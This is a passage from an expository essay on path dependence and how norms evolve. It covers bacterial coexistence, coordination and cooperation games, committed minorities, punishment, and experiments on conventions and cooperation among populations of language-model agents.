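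Rules of conduct could interact in the same way. A merchant community that starts by lending on trust within families may gain little from written contracts later, while one that adopts contracts first may then find it profitable to deal with strangers. Whether a community gets stuck with its early rules would depend on how easily it can change several at once. People can do this by copying a neighbour, but bacteria in separate flasks can't copy each other.

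### Lineages that share a flask

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes a population in which two lineages coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, although the theory of competition for nutrients predicts that only one lineage per flask will survive when a single sugar limits growth. Researchers call the two lineages L and S, after the large and small colonies they form. Both kept evolving, and no third type arose that could replace them both. In another population, Ara−3, three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before one of them produced the citrate-users, and cells unable to use citrate persisted afterwards.

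This is possible because bacteria change their own surroundings. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes how one group's metabolism can create a niche that another group evolves to fill. In one of its populations, a new mutation spread rapidly through one lineage and then stopped, which a mutation with a fixed advantage would not have done. Citrate-users seem to have opened a niche of this kind, since The LTEE, the experiment's website, lists a 2023 paper by Turner, Blount and colleagues on the cross-feeding that evolved after them. (Cross-feeding means that one lineage lives partly on what another releases.)

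The daily cycle can also divide the population in a flask into coexisting lineages, because food is plentiful at first and then runs out. *Trusting the hand that feeds* simulated populations under a similar routine and found coexistence in 21 of the 44 that survived, though some of it was temporary. The same rules led to different numbers of surviving lineages. Coexistence recurs more reliably in other settings. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* cites an experiment in which *E. coli* in tubes repeatedly evolved stable coexisting groups.

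The LTEE's list of studies also includes one on communities of only two strains, which suggests that even these can diversify in different ways. Populations may usually end up with two lineages, but the traits of those lineages may still depend on history.

### Three strains in a circle

Physical mixing can matter as much as genes. Some *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill other *E. coli*. Producers, sensitive cells and resistant cells compete in a rock–paper–scissors pattern. Producers kill sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and resistant cells outgrow producers because making the toxin slows growth even more.

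In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues found that the three strains coexisted on a plate but not in a mixed flask. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains the difference. On a plate, each strain grows in patches and competes mostly at the edges, so a strain that loses ground in one place can gain it in another. In a mixed flask, toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere. Once they are gone, no other strain limits the resistant strain, which outgrows the producers.

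Mixing also affects whether the starting numbers matter. In a mixed flask with only producers and sensitive cells, the starting numbers determine the winner. Producers that start out rare lose because they release too little toxin to kill off the sensitive cells, they alone bear the burden of making it, and any food they free up goes mostly to their rivals. Producers that start out common can kill the sensitive cells and win. On a plate, even a small colony of producers can poison its neighbours and grow into the space, which removes much of the disadvantage of being rare.

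The weakest strain can win a circular contest. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains, each making a different toxin that killed the next strain in the circle. The weakest strain kills its victims slowly, so many of them survive and go on killing the strain that threatens it.

### Gould against Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for history in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He was impressed by fossils about 500 million years old that show many body plans no living animal has. He thought luck largely determined which body plans survived. He expected that rewinding life to that time and letting it run again would produce a very different living world, almost certainly without humans.

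Blount and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that Gould described two different experiments, one that replays evolution from identical conditions and one that changes something small at the start. Lenski's twelve populations test the first, and their citrate result supports Gould much more than their fitness result does. Neither result can settle what would happen over 500 million years.

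Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to reinterpret the same fossils, thinks that evolution has few workable outcomes and that lineages keep reaching them from different starting points. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Some other extinct reptiles came to look so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists misidentified them. These cases are better evidence of convergence than twelve copies of one bacterium could be, because the lineages started out different.

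But a list of successes does not show how often convergence fails. Blount makes this criticism of Conway Morris's examples and discusses a more systematic count by Geerat Vermeij. Of 78 major evolutionary innovations, 55 had arisen more than once and 23 apparently only once. The unique ones tend to be older, so other instances may have vanished from the record. Vermeij also used a loose standard of independence, so he may have overcounted repeats by treating some lineages as independent when they shared inherited genetic machinery.

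Islands provide a fairer test. On four Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards independently evolved many of the same body types for the same ways of life. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean apparently had similar opportunities but evolved a different range of types. Blount and colleagues see this as part of a broader pattern in which close relatives often evolve alike and distant relatives do so less often. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses a finger. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* that history can also constrain evolution within *E. coli*.

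Conway Morris calls the citrate result "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between cells. He is right that an innovation can be very unlikely in one population and close to inevitable across all bacteria. But his reply depends on many lineages evolving independently, and on the successful ones being able to spread or pass the innovation to others. Lenski's populations are sealed off from one another, so the innovation cannot spread between them. If someone mixed all twelve, the citrate-users would probably spread, and the most striking difference among the populations might disappear.

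## Two conventions competing in one population

Mixing can spread a useful trait among bacteria because a cell that can use citrate benefits even if no other cell can. But many human practices benefit a person only if other people follow them too. As in the stag hunt, a better practice of this kind may fail to spread even though everyone can see it and is free to copy it.

Suppose merchants meet in random pairs. Those who follow norm A invest in a joint voyage, and those who follow norm B trade alone. If both merchants invest, each earns 4. A merchant who invests while the other trades alone earns nothing. Trading alone always earns 3.

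| | meets an A follower | meets a B follower |
|---|---|---|
| A follower earns | 4 | 0 |
| B follower earns | 3 | 3 |

If a share x of the merchants follow A, an A follower earns 4x on average and a B follower earns 3. By the threshold formula given earlier, the two do equally well at x* = 3/4. A followers average 2.8 and lose ground when 70% of merchants follow A, but average 3.2 and gain ground when 80% do. All-A and all-B are therefore both stable, although everyone earns 4 under all-A and only 3 under all-B.

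Moving from B to A would eventually make everyone richer, but it also keeps average income below its starting level for most of the transition. When a share x of merchants follows A, the average income of all merchants is 4x² + 3(1 − x). This falls from 3 when no one follows A to about 2.44 when 37.5% do, and returns to 3 only at 75%.

B has the larger basin of attraction, so it is the risk-dominant norm. In a game like this, the risk-dominant norm is the better choice for a merchant who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow either norm. Here that merchant expects (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from A and 3 from B. In the earlier notation, B is risk-dominant when c + d > a + b. A is the efficient norm because everyone earns more when all follow A than when all follow B, so a risk-dominant norm need not be efficient.

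### Rare errors

So far, the starting share alone has determined the outcome. Two papers from 1993 examined what changes when people occasionally choose the wrong norm, by mistake or as an experiment. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) studied a finite population in which more successful strategies spread but mutations can occur in every period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young) studied players who choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others have done, and sometimes make mistakes. Both found that rare but persistent errors greatly reduce the number of outcomes to expect in the long run, often to one.

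In a population of 100 agents, for example, each agent chooses a norm every period. It has a 99% chance of choosing the norm that would have earned more against the other 99 agents' last choices, and a 1% chance of choosing the other norm by mistake. Most periods have about one mistake, and the agent who made it returns to the common norm in the next period.

Suppose everyone follows A and 25 agents switch to B by mistake at the same time. Each remaining A follower now faces 74 A followers and 25 B followers, so A would earn 4 × 74/99 = 2.99, slightly less than the 3 that B earns. These 75 agents switch to B. The 25 who erred each face one more A follower, so they switch back to A, but in the next period they are the minority and return to B. The whole population then follows B. Moving the population from B to A in the same way takes 76 simultaneous errors.

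Each extra error that a switch needs makes it about a hundred times less likely. Leaving B takes 51 more errors than leaving A, so it is less likely by a factor of around 10¹⁰². In the long run, the population switches back and forth but spends almost all of its time at B. If errors become rarer, both switches take longer to happen and the share of time spent at B grows.

An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it stays above zero as the error rate shrinks towards zero. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* traces the concept to Foster and Young in 1990. In this example, only all-B is stochastically stable. Errors therefore reduce the two stable outcomes to one, which does not depend on where the population starts but leaves everyone poorer than the other outcome would.

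### How long the switch takes

The chance of at least 25 errors among 100 agents in one period is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷, so the average wait for the easier switch, from A to B, is close to 10²⁷ periods. If a period lasts a day, that is more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe. The switch from B to A takes about 10¹²⁹ periods.

For any real population of this kind, then, the long-run result makes no practical difference. If the merchants begin with A, they will keep it for the rest of their lives. Ellison (1993) drew this conclusion in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* for large populations in which anyone may meet anyone, where play depends largely on history.

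The wait depends heavily on population size and error rate. With 20 agents, five simultaneous errors are enough to leave A, and the average wait falls to about 730,000 periods. With 100 agents who err 10% of the time, the average wait is about 76,000 periods. The number of errors needed rises in proportion to the population, so for a given error rate the wait grows roughly exponentially with population size. Chance errors might therefore change the norm in a village, but not in a nation where everyone deals with everyone else.

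Ellison's main point was that people usually deal with a few neighbours. If the 100 agents are arranged in a ring and each deals only with the agent on either side, an agent with one A neighbour and one B neighbour would average 2 from A and 3 from B. A single B neighbour is therefore enough to make B the better choice. If two adjacent agents choose B by mistake in the same period, the agents next to them switch to B, and the original two stay with B because each has the other as a neighbour. The block of B agents grows by one agent at each end every period and covers the ring in 49 periods.

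Two adjacent agents somewhere in the ring err in the same period about once in 100 periods. The change therefore takes roughly 150 periods or fewer, compared with 10²⁷ when everyone deals with everyone. The ring changes only from A to B. A block of A followers in a ring of B followers shrinks from both ends, because the agents at its edges each have a B neighbour.

As *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* explains, this finding has led to a more general one, that small, close-knit groups speed up the adoption of an innovation by letting it establish itself locally and then spread. But this helps only a norm that can survive where its followers meet those of the other norm. In the ring, that is the risk-dominant norm, whether or not it is the better one. If the payoff from trading alone were 1.5 instead of 3, A would be both efficient and risk dominant, and neighbours would spread it just as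 fast.

Local dealing therefore makes convergence more likely and history less important. It had the opposite effect on the three strains of toxin-making bacteria, where growing in patches preserved variety because each strain beat one of the others and lost to the third. Here, B gains at every border it shares with A.

### Copying whoever earns most

The agents in these calculations work out which norm would give the highest payoff against the population. Real people may instead copy whoever is doing well. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, studied agents who meet in random pairs and move towards the strategy with the higher realised average payoff. As errors become rare, this process selects the efficient norm and reaches it relatively quickly.

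The merchant example shows how this can happen. Suppose all 100 merchants follow B, two of them switch to A by mistake, and chance pairs those two together. Both earn 4 while everyone else earns 3. The merchants compare average earnings, see that A did better, and all copy it. Two merchants make this mistake in the same period about 18% of the time, and they then have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired, so the average wait is about 535 periods. For the population to return to B, at least 21 merchants must switch to B at once and nearly all of them must meet A followers, which takes around 10²² periods.

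So the same payoffs and error rate lead to B under one way of learning and to A under the other. The imitators reach A, the better norm, because they draw the wrong conclusion from a lucky meeting. An agent who reasoned correctly would notice that A had earned a high payoff only because two rare followers had met, and would stay with B. The result also depends on random pairing, because if each agent met all the others before anyone copied, the two A followers would average 4/99, about 0.04, and no one would imitate them.

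Error rates may also depend on the norm. In *Rules and Mutation*, Juang and Sabourian (2021) argue that if errors represent experiments, people should make fewer of them when they are doing well. They cite laboratory studies in which people departed from their best reply more often when staying with it paid less. They also cite a 1996 proof by Bergin and Lipman that, if error rates can vary freely between states, errors can select any outcome that was stable without them.

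If higher earners err less often, this could favour A, because A followers earn more than B followers. But in the model with 100 agents who choose best replies, the error rates would have to differ enormously. When B followers err 1% of the time, A becomes the favoured norm only if A followers err less than about once in 1.3 million choices.

Juang and Sabourian get a stronger result by letting agents adopt rules, which map the history of play to an action, and copy the rules that have done best. Some rules can enter a population by playing as well as the established ones. One further deviation then acts as a signal, and everyone using them switches norms together. In a two-player game this takes at most three errors, however large the population. If people also err less when they earn more, selection favours the outcome that is best for whoever does worst. For the merchants, that is A. But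 if the error rate is the same everywhere and enough rules are available, any outcome can survive.

In these models, an efficient norm and a risk-dominant norm can both be stable. Errors favour different norms in different models, because their effect depends on how people learn, whom they meet and when they experiment. Payoffs alone therefore cannot predict which norm would prevail, even after unlimited time.

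### Committed minorities among people

A group that refuses to follow a norm can also overturn it. Social scientists call the smallest group that can do this a critical mass. Unlike agents who depart from the norm by mistake, its members choose the alternative in every period, regardless of the outcome. Their values include a rule they will not break, while the rest of the population cares about matching its partners.

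*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the experiment had 10 groups of 20 participants, who earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, confederates of the researchers tried to change it. The researchers assigned participants at random, let everyone in a group meet everyone else, and varied the share of confederates. The experiment supports a critical mass of about 25%, and minorities that reached it consistently overturned the established norm.

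(The 25 errors needed to leave norm A in the merchants' game match this figure only by coincidence. There, B had the advantage of paying more against a mixed population. In the experiment, neither norm paid more than the other.)

If two norms pay equally, the threshold formula gives 50%, and the researchers themselves point out, in Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, that standard stability analysis would require 51% of a group to start the change. Short memories can explain why far fewer are enough. Suppose each person remembers the names that their last three partners used and chooses whichever was in the majority. Let p be the committed share and q the chance that a random partner uses the new name. An uncommitted person uses it with probability 3q² − 2q³, the chance that at least two of three partners did. At rest, therefore,

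q = p + (1 − p)(3q² − 2q³)

When p is below one-ninth, this equation has a solution with q under a quarter, and the new name stops spreading there. When p is above one-ninth, the only solution is q = 1, so a committed minority of just over 11% can get everyone to switch. This happens because some people meet two members of the minority in quick succession and start using the new name themselves, which exposes others to it. If people remember five partners, the threshold rises to about 16.5%, and it approaches 50% as they remember more.

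The 25% figure therefore applies to one kind of group and task. Theoretical models give a critical mass of 10% to 40%, and estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for the place of women in corporate leadership. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that in 2021 Andreoni and colleagues predicted where a tipping point would fall from measurable features of the population, which would not be possible if it were the same everywhere.

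A larger difficulty in applying the experiment to competition is that the researchers kept the number of confederates fixed, regardless of their earnings. In a group that is 25% committed, a committed member at first fails to match about three-quarters of partners. If earnings affected how many people held each norm, the minority would shrink while it waited for the others to change. It could succeed only if they changed quickly, or if something outside the game, such as recruitment or children, replenished its numbers.

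### Language models that settle on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment on artificial agents. Each population consisted of copies of one large language model, usually 24. The program paired two agents at a time, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five interactions but did not mention the population or how the program picked partners. The program shuffled the list every time so that no letter had an advantage from its position.

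All four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached a common name without being told to agree as a group. Populations of up to 200 agents did so as well. Consensus usually took about 15 rounds of play across the population.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though every letter earned the same reward, and the favourites differed from model to model. Individual preferences explain part of this. When the whole alphabet was available, single agents overwhelmingly chose "A", and so did the population. But a population could also favour a letter when its individual members did not.

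Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with the two names Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. A preference for M appeared at their third interaction. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but with Q and M swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that had failed twice were therefore more likely to move to M than to Q, so later partners met M more often and the population usually settled on it. The researchers call this a collective bias, and a test of isolated agents with empty memories would not have detected it.

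Once a population had settled on one name, the researchers added committed agents, which always used the other name. The critical mass needed to switch the population ranged from about 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the direction of the change. Populations of Llama 3.1 that started in complete agreement on the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents.

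The payoffs create two equally good equilibria, so based on the payoffs alone, either name should last. With these agents, only one name lasted, and populations converged on it whichever name they started with. In other models both names were stable, but one was more stable than the other. The way agents respond to their own histories can therefore remove path dependence that the payoffs would allow.

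Later work has confirmed that no single threshold applies to language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports tests of how large a minority it takes to overturn a convention, run on many models with 24 agents each. Two models switched conventions with a minority of 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two others the convention survived every minority tested, and two never formed a convention. Conventions also formed 2 to 28 times faster than in the standard mathematical model of the game.

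### Which rival a norm faces

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight emotion words, with four newer sets of agents. To study large populations, they used equations based on how the models respond to each possible memory, and checked these against simulations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened spontaneously, and no committed group could reverse them, whatever its size. For some pairs in Llama populations, neither word could hold a stable consensus.

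A convention's stability therefore depends partly on its rivals. One that withstands a direct challenge may give way to a third convention, which then gives way to the original challenger. Flint and colleagues found such indirect routes, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate reduced the total committed share needed. With a few exceptions, the words behaved as though they could be ranked from strong to weak. The availability of a third word could also be enough to weaken a convention, even if no one promoted that word. So a norm that looks secure against the alternatives people know about may become fragile when a new alternative appears.

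In the same study, the critical mass varied with population size and levelled off only in larger populations, so a result for 24 agents may not hold for thousands. All these games also give players the same reward whichever word they agree on, whereas norms about honesty or property differ in how much people gain from them. The experiments therefore test how a population coordinates, but not how those differences affect the outcome.

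All the populations described so far contained copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. The paper attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat whatever name is in the majority in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. The stronger agents therefore switch names less often, and the others adjust to them. No name in these games is better than any other, so the outcome reflects how firmly the most capable models stick to a name.

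## Repeated dealings in which many norms can be enforced

A merchant who follows the common convention has no reason to abandon it, because he does best by matching the others. Honesty is different, because someone surrounded by honest traders can often gain by cheating one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, which models this problem, the payoffs are, as before, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector and 0 for the cooperator he exploits. Defection always gives the higher payoff in a single meeting, but traders who expect to meet again can base their later conduct on what happened earlier.

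### The threat of retaliation

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and from then on defect forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. A player who keeps cooperating gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and a player who defects now gets

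5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains a player 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the discounted losses add up to 2, the same as the gain.

The players must not know which round is the last. If they know that they will meet exactly 100 times, neither can be punished later for defecting in round 100, so both defect. Then they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

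### The folk theorem

Retaliation can support other arrangements besides permanent cooperation. The table shows four norms for the same two players, each backed by the threat of permanent defection.

| Norm | Average payoffs | Smallest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.50 |
| Both cooperate in every second round and defect in the others | 2 and 2 | 0.71 |
| One always cooperates, the other defects in every second round | 4 and 1.5 | 0.84 |
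| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | any |

The third norm is exploitation. The exploited player goes along with it because refusing would bring 1 a round instead of 1.5.

The general result is the folk theorem, which holds that any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if it gives every player more than their minimax value and the players care enough about the future. The minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In this game it is 1, which any player can guarantee by defecting. The theorem therefore allows a continuum of equilibria, some fair, some lopsided, and some barely better than permanent defection.

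A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the folk theorem still holds when threats must be credible. It always holds with two players, but with more it requires a condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment. They also studied long games with a known end, in which each player suspects that the other might be slightly irrational. Players can then sustain cooperation or any other outcome in the continuum, depending on what kind of irrationality they suspect.

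The theorem identifies norms that can last once everyone expects them. It gives no reason to think that a population will reach a good one, or that two populations will reach the same one.

### Axelrod's tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a contest to look for the best way to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He asked game theorists for computer programs and played them all against one another, 200 rounds to a game (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*). The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

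Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner within a game, because it defects only after its partner has. It wins a tournament by earning a lot with partners that cooperate, so its success depends on which other programs enter. Suppose the entrants are tit-for-tat, a program that always defects and one that always cooperates, and each also plays a copy of itself. Over 200 rounds a game, the defector totals 1,404 points and tit-for-tat 1,399. The defector wins because it earns 1,000 points against the unconditional cooperator. If a second tit-for-tat program enters, each of the two totals 1,999 and the defector only 1,608.

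Mistakes also change the ranking. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake interrupts them. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) found that another simple strategy did better in simulations with mutation and selection. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. After a single mistake, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperating.

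But win-stay, lose-shift is also vulnerable, because with these payoffs a rare permanent defector does slightly better than the players around it for any δ below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting against the defector, which therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 per round, the same as each win-stay player earns against another, but the defector gets the 5 first, and earlier payoffs count for more.

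### Populations that drift between norms

Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies were evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable. In a population where everyone cooperates, strategies that differ only in how they respond to defection earn the same payoff, so selection cannot keep their shares from changing.

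Suppose games last ten rounds on average. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn the same 30 from each partner as everyone else, so their numbers can rise by chance. A rare defector earns 14 from a tit-for-tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, the defector averages more than 30 and spreads.

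A population of defectors can break down in a similar way. Players who defect first and then copy their partner behave just like permanent defectors while everyone is defecting, so they too can accumulate by drift. Once they exceed about a tenth of the population, a newcomer that retaliates only after two defections in a row earns more than the defectors, because it loses the first round to a copier and then the two cooperate for the rest of the game.

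García and van Veelen explain that every Nash equilibrium in this game has such an exit if there are enough rounds and no limit on the available strategies. In both the theory and their simulations, populations move among equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They argue that the average level of cooperation depends more on how mutation introduces new strategies than on how sophisticated the players are. Early events then influence which norm is common at a given date but don't fix one forever, much as in the chaotic plankton model. Drift is slow in a large population, though, so a norm could last a long time.

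*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of error. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors cause every sequence to occur sometimes, so strategies that respond differently no longer earn the same payoff.

Permanent defection passes this test. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, win-stay, lose-shift would also pass whenever δ is above one half. A cooperative population and a defecting one could then both be stable under the same payoffs, and the outcome would again depend on the starting point. In the conventions game, rare errors eventually moved a population from one norm to another. Here they can also help keep a population at its norm, by exposing variants that would otherwise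 have drifted in.

### Punishment that can support anything

Retaliation by withdrawing cooperation works poorly in a large group. If one of 20 villagers neglects a shared ditch and another stops digging in response, the other 18 suffer as well. Groups can instead penalize only the violator, for example with a fine, a beating or exclusion. Such penalties can sustain cooperation or any other behavior, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) argue in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

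An example shows how punishment can sustain "anything else." Suppose a group has 20 members, and each imposes a loss of 0.2 on anyone else who breaks a norm. A violator loses 3.8 in total, so members do better to obey any norm that lowers their own payoff by less than that. Now let the norm be a ritual that lowers the performer's payoff by 3 and every other member's by 0.1. When all 20 perform it, each loses 3 + 1.9 = 4.9. A member who stops alone saves 3 but loses 3.8 to punishment, so nobody stops, whether the norm helps or harms the group.

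The absence of the ritual is also stable. A penalty of 0.2 per punisher outweighs a cost of 3 only if more than 15 others punish. If the people who perform the ritual are the ones who enforce it, a group will abandon it when few perform it and keep it when nearly everyone does. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) likewise finds that norms which lower both individual and group payoffs can be stable. Selection within a group does not remove the worst of these norms, but competition between groups might.

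### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Punishers usually lose something too. If a punisher loses 0.05 for each loss of 0.2 imposed, a member who obeys the norm but leaves enforcement to others avoids losing 0.05 at every violation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that non-punishing cooperators can exploit. If non-punishers multiply until 15 or fewer members would act against a violator, members no longer do better by performing the ritual, and its enforcement collapses. Enforcement of a useful norm that imposed the same losses would collapse as well.

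One remedy is to treat failure to punish as a violation too. A member who avoids punishing someone to save 0.05 then loses 3.8. Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs rely on the same idea, with punishments at each level enforcing those at the level below. The levels continue without end, but a single rule can cover them all by requiring members to punish anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. If everyone in the group complies, nobody has to punish anyone. However, members must be able to see who failed to punish, which is harder than seeing who failed to perform a ritual.

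Spatial clustering can also eliminate cooperators who do not punish. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* simulates this on a grid. At first, these cooperators outnumber "moralists", who cooperate and punish. The two kinds then separate into clusters with defectors between them. The defectors take over the non-punishers' clusters but not the moralists', so the non-punishers disappear without anyone punishing them.

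None of this explains how punishers become common. In the ritual example, five punishers would take on the burden of enforcement without deterring anyone. Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that coordination can overcome this problem, because punishers who first find out how many others would join them can hold back when the penalty would be too weak to work. When a norm can start while it is rare, a group's history has less influence on where it ends up, because a group without enforcement need not stay that way.

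### A harmful norm in the laboratory

People do punish in ways these models require. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) observe that laboratory and field data suggest people punish non-cooperators even in one-off encounters. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested experimentally whether people would also enforce a norm that made their group poorer.

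Four players could each keep their money or put some of it into a common pool. In the destructive version, every unit contributed returned 0.2 to each of the four, so it cost the contributor 0.8 and the group 0.2. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 when they could punish one another. Players who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds, which is what the extra contributions alone would cost.

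Low contributors received most of the punishment. In a second experiment, new subjects read the instructions, rated how appropriate each contribution would be, and earned a reward for guessing the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that did not waste money. Subjects who saw records of groups that had punished heavily condemned zero contributions more strongly.

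Participants probably brought the norm from outside the laboratory, where contributing usually helps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that punishment can preserve a harmful norm than that it can create one. Contributions were also well below what a fully enforced norm would produce, and 20 rounds are too few to show whether the norm would last.

### Generations of language models

The same questions arise for AI agents that deal with many strangers and learn from their predecessors. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies these questions with the donor game, in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The same two agents never meet again, so only third parties who know a donor's record can punish it for giving little.

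A simple rule is to give only to those who have given. It resists free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost of giving. If b is twice c, donors must know the record more than half the time. But the rule has the same weakness as tit-for-tat, because unconditional givers can spread by chance and free riders can then exploit them. Stable norms must also excuse donors who refuse to give to someone with a bad reputation, because otherwise punishing someone would damage the punisher's own reputation.

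Vallinder and Hughes did not program any such norm. Each population had 12 copies of one language model, and each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy before 12 rounds of play. Donors saw what their recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

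The three models, all from 2024, produced different results. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Final resources declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms. Some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for several generations and then crashed. In strategies from randomly chosen agents, the opening gift rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth for Claude, and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

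Runs of the same model also diverged. Claude's populations reached high cooperation in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold will end in mutual defection, which would make the outcome path dependent. But with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the three most generous starts would be the three successes even if initial generosity had no effect.

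In a variant, donors could spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Average resources rose substantially for Claude agents, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and fell for Gemini agents, which punished in 14.29%. The option to punish therefore had opposite effects, depending on how each model used it.

The trends may come from how each model rewrites strategies rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model consistently shifts strategies in one direction, its populations would move that way even if survivors were chosen at random. The differences between models would then reflect their training more than the competition.

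### What later experiments changed

Two later models changed how reputation works. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses language models' judgments in a mathematical model of a population playing the donation game, in which players choose whether to give. Observers label each donor good or bad, and donors act on the labels. This model can show how a judge's moral standards affect cooperation among others, even if the judge never plays.

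*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also used language models as the players but removed their direct view of one another's records. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it can publish an assessment for everyone to read. Vallinder and Hughes had proposed such gossip as a next step. Each agent is instructed to care only about its own long-run payoff, so any cooperation is a strategy rather than something the agent was told to value.

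In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of selection from the model's own leanings. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, and did not know how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. One market paid 100 units for every answer and charged 500 for each wrong one, so an agent broke even at 80% accuracy. The other did not penalize errors but charged for every token, or fragment of text, the agent produced. In a third condition, the program chose at random which agents to remove and whose prompts to copy.

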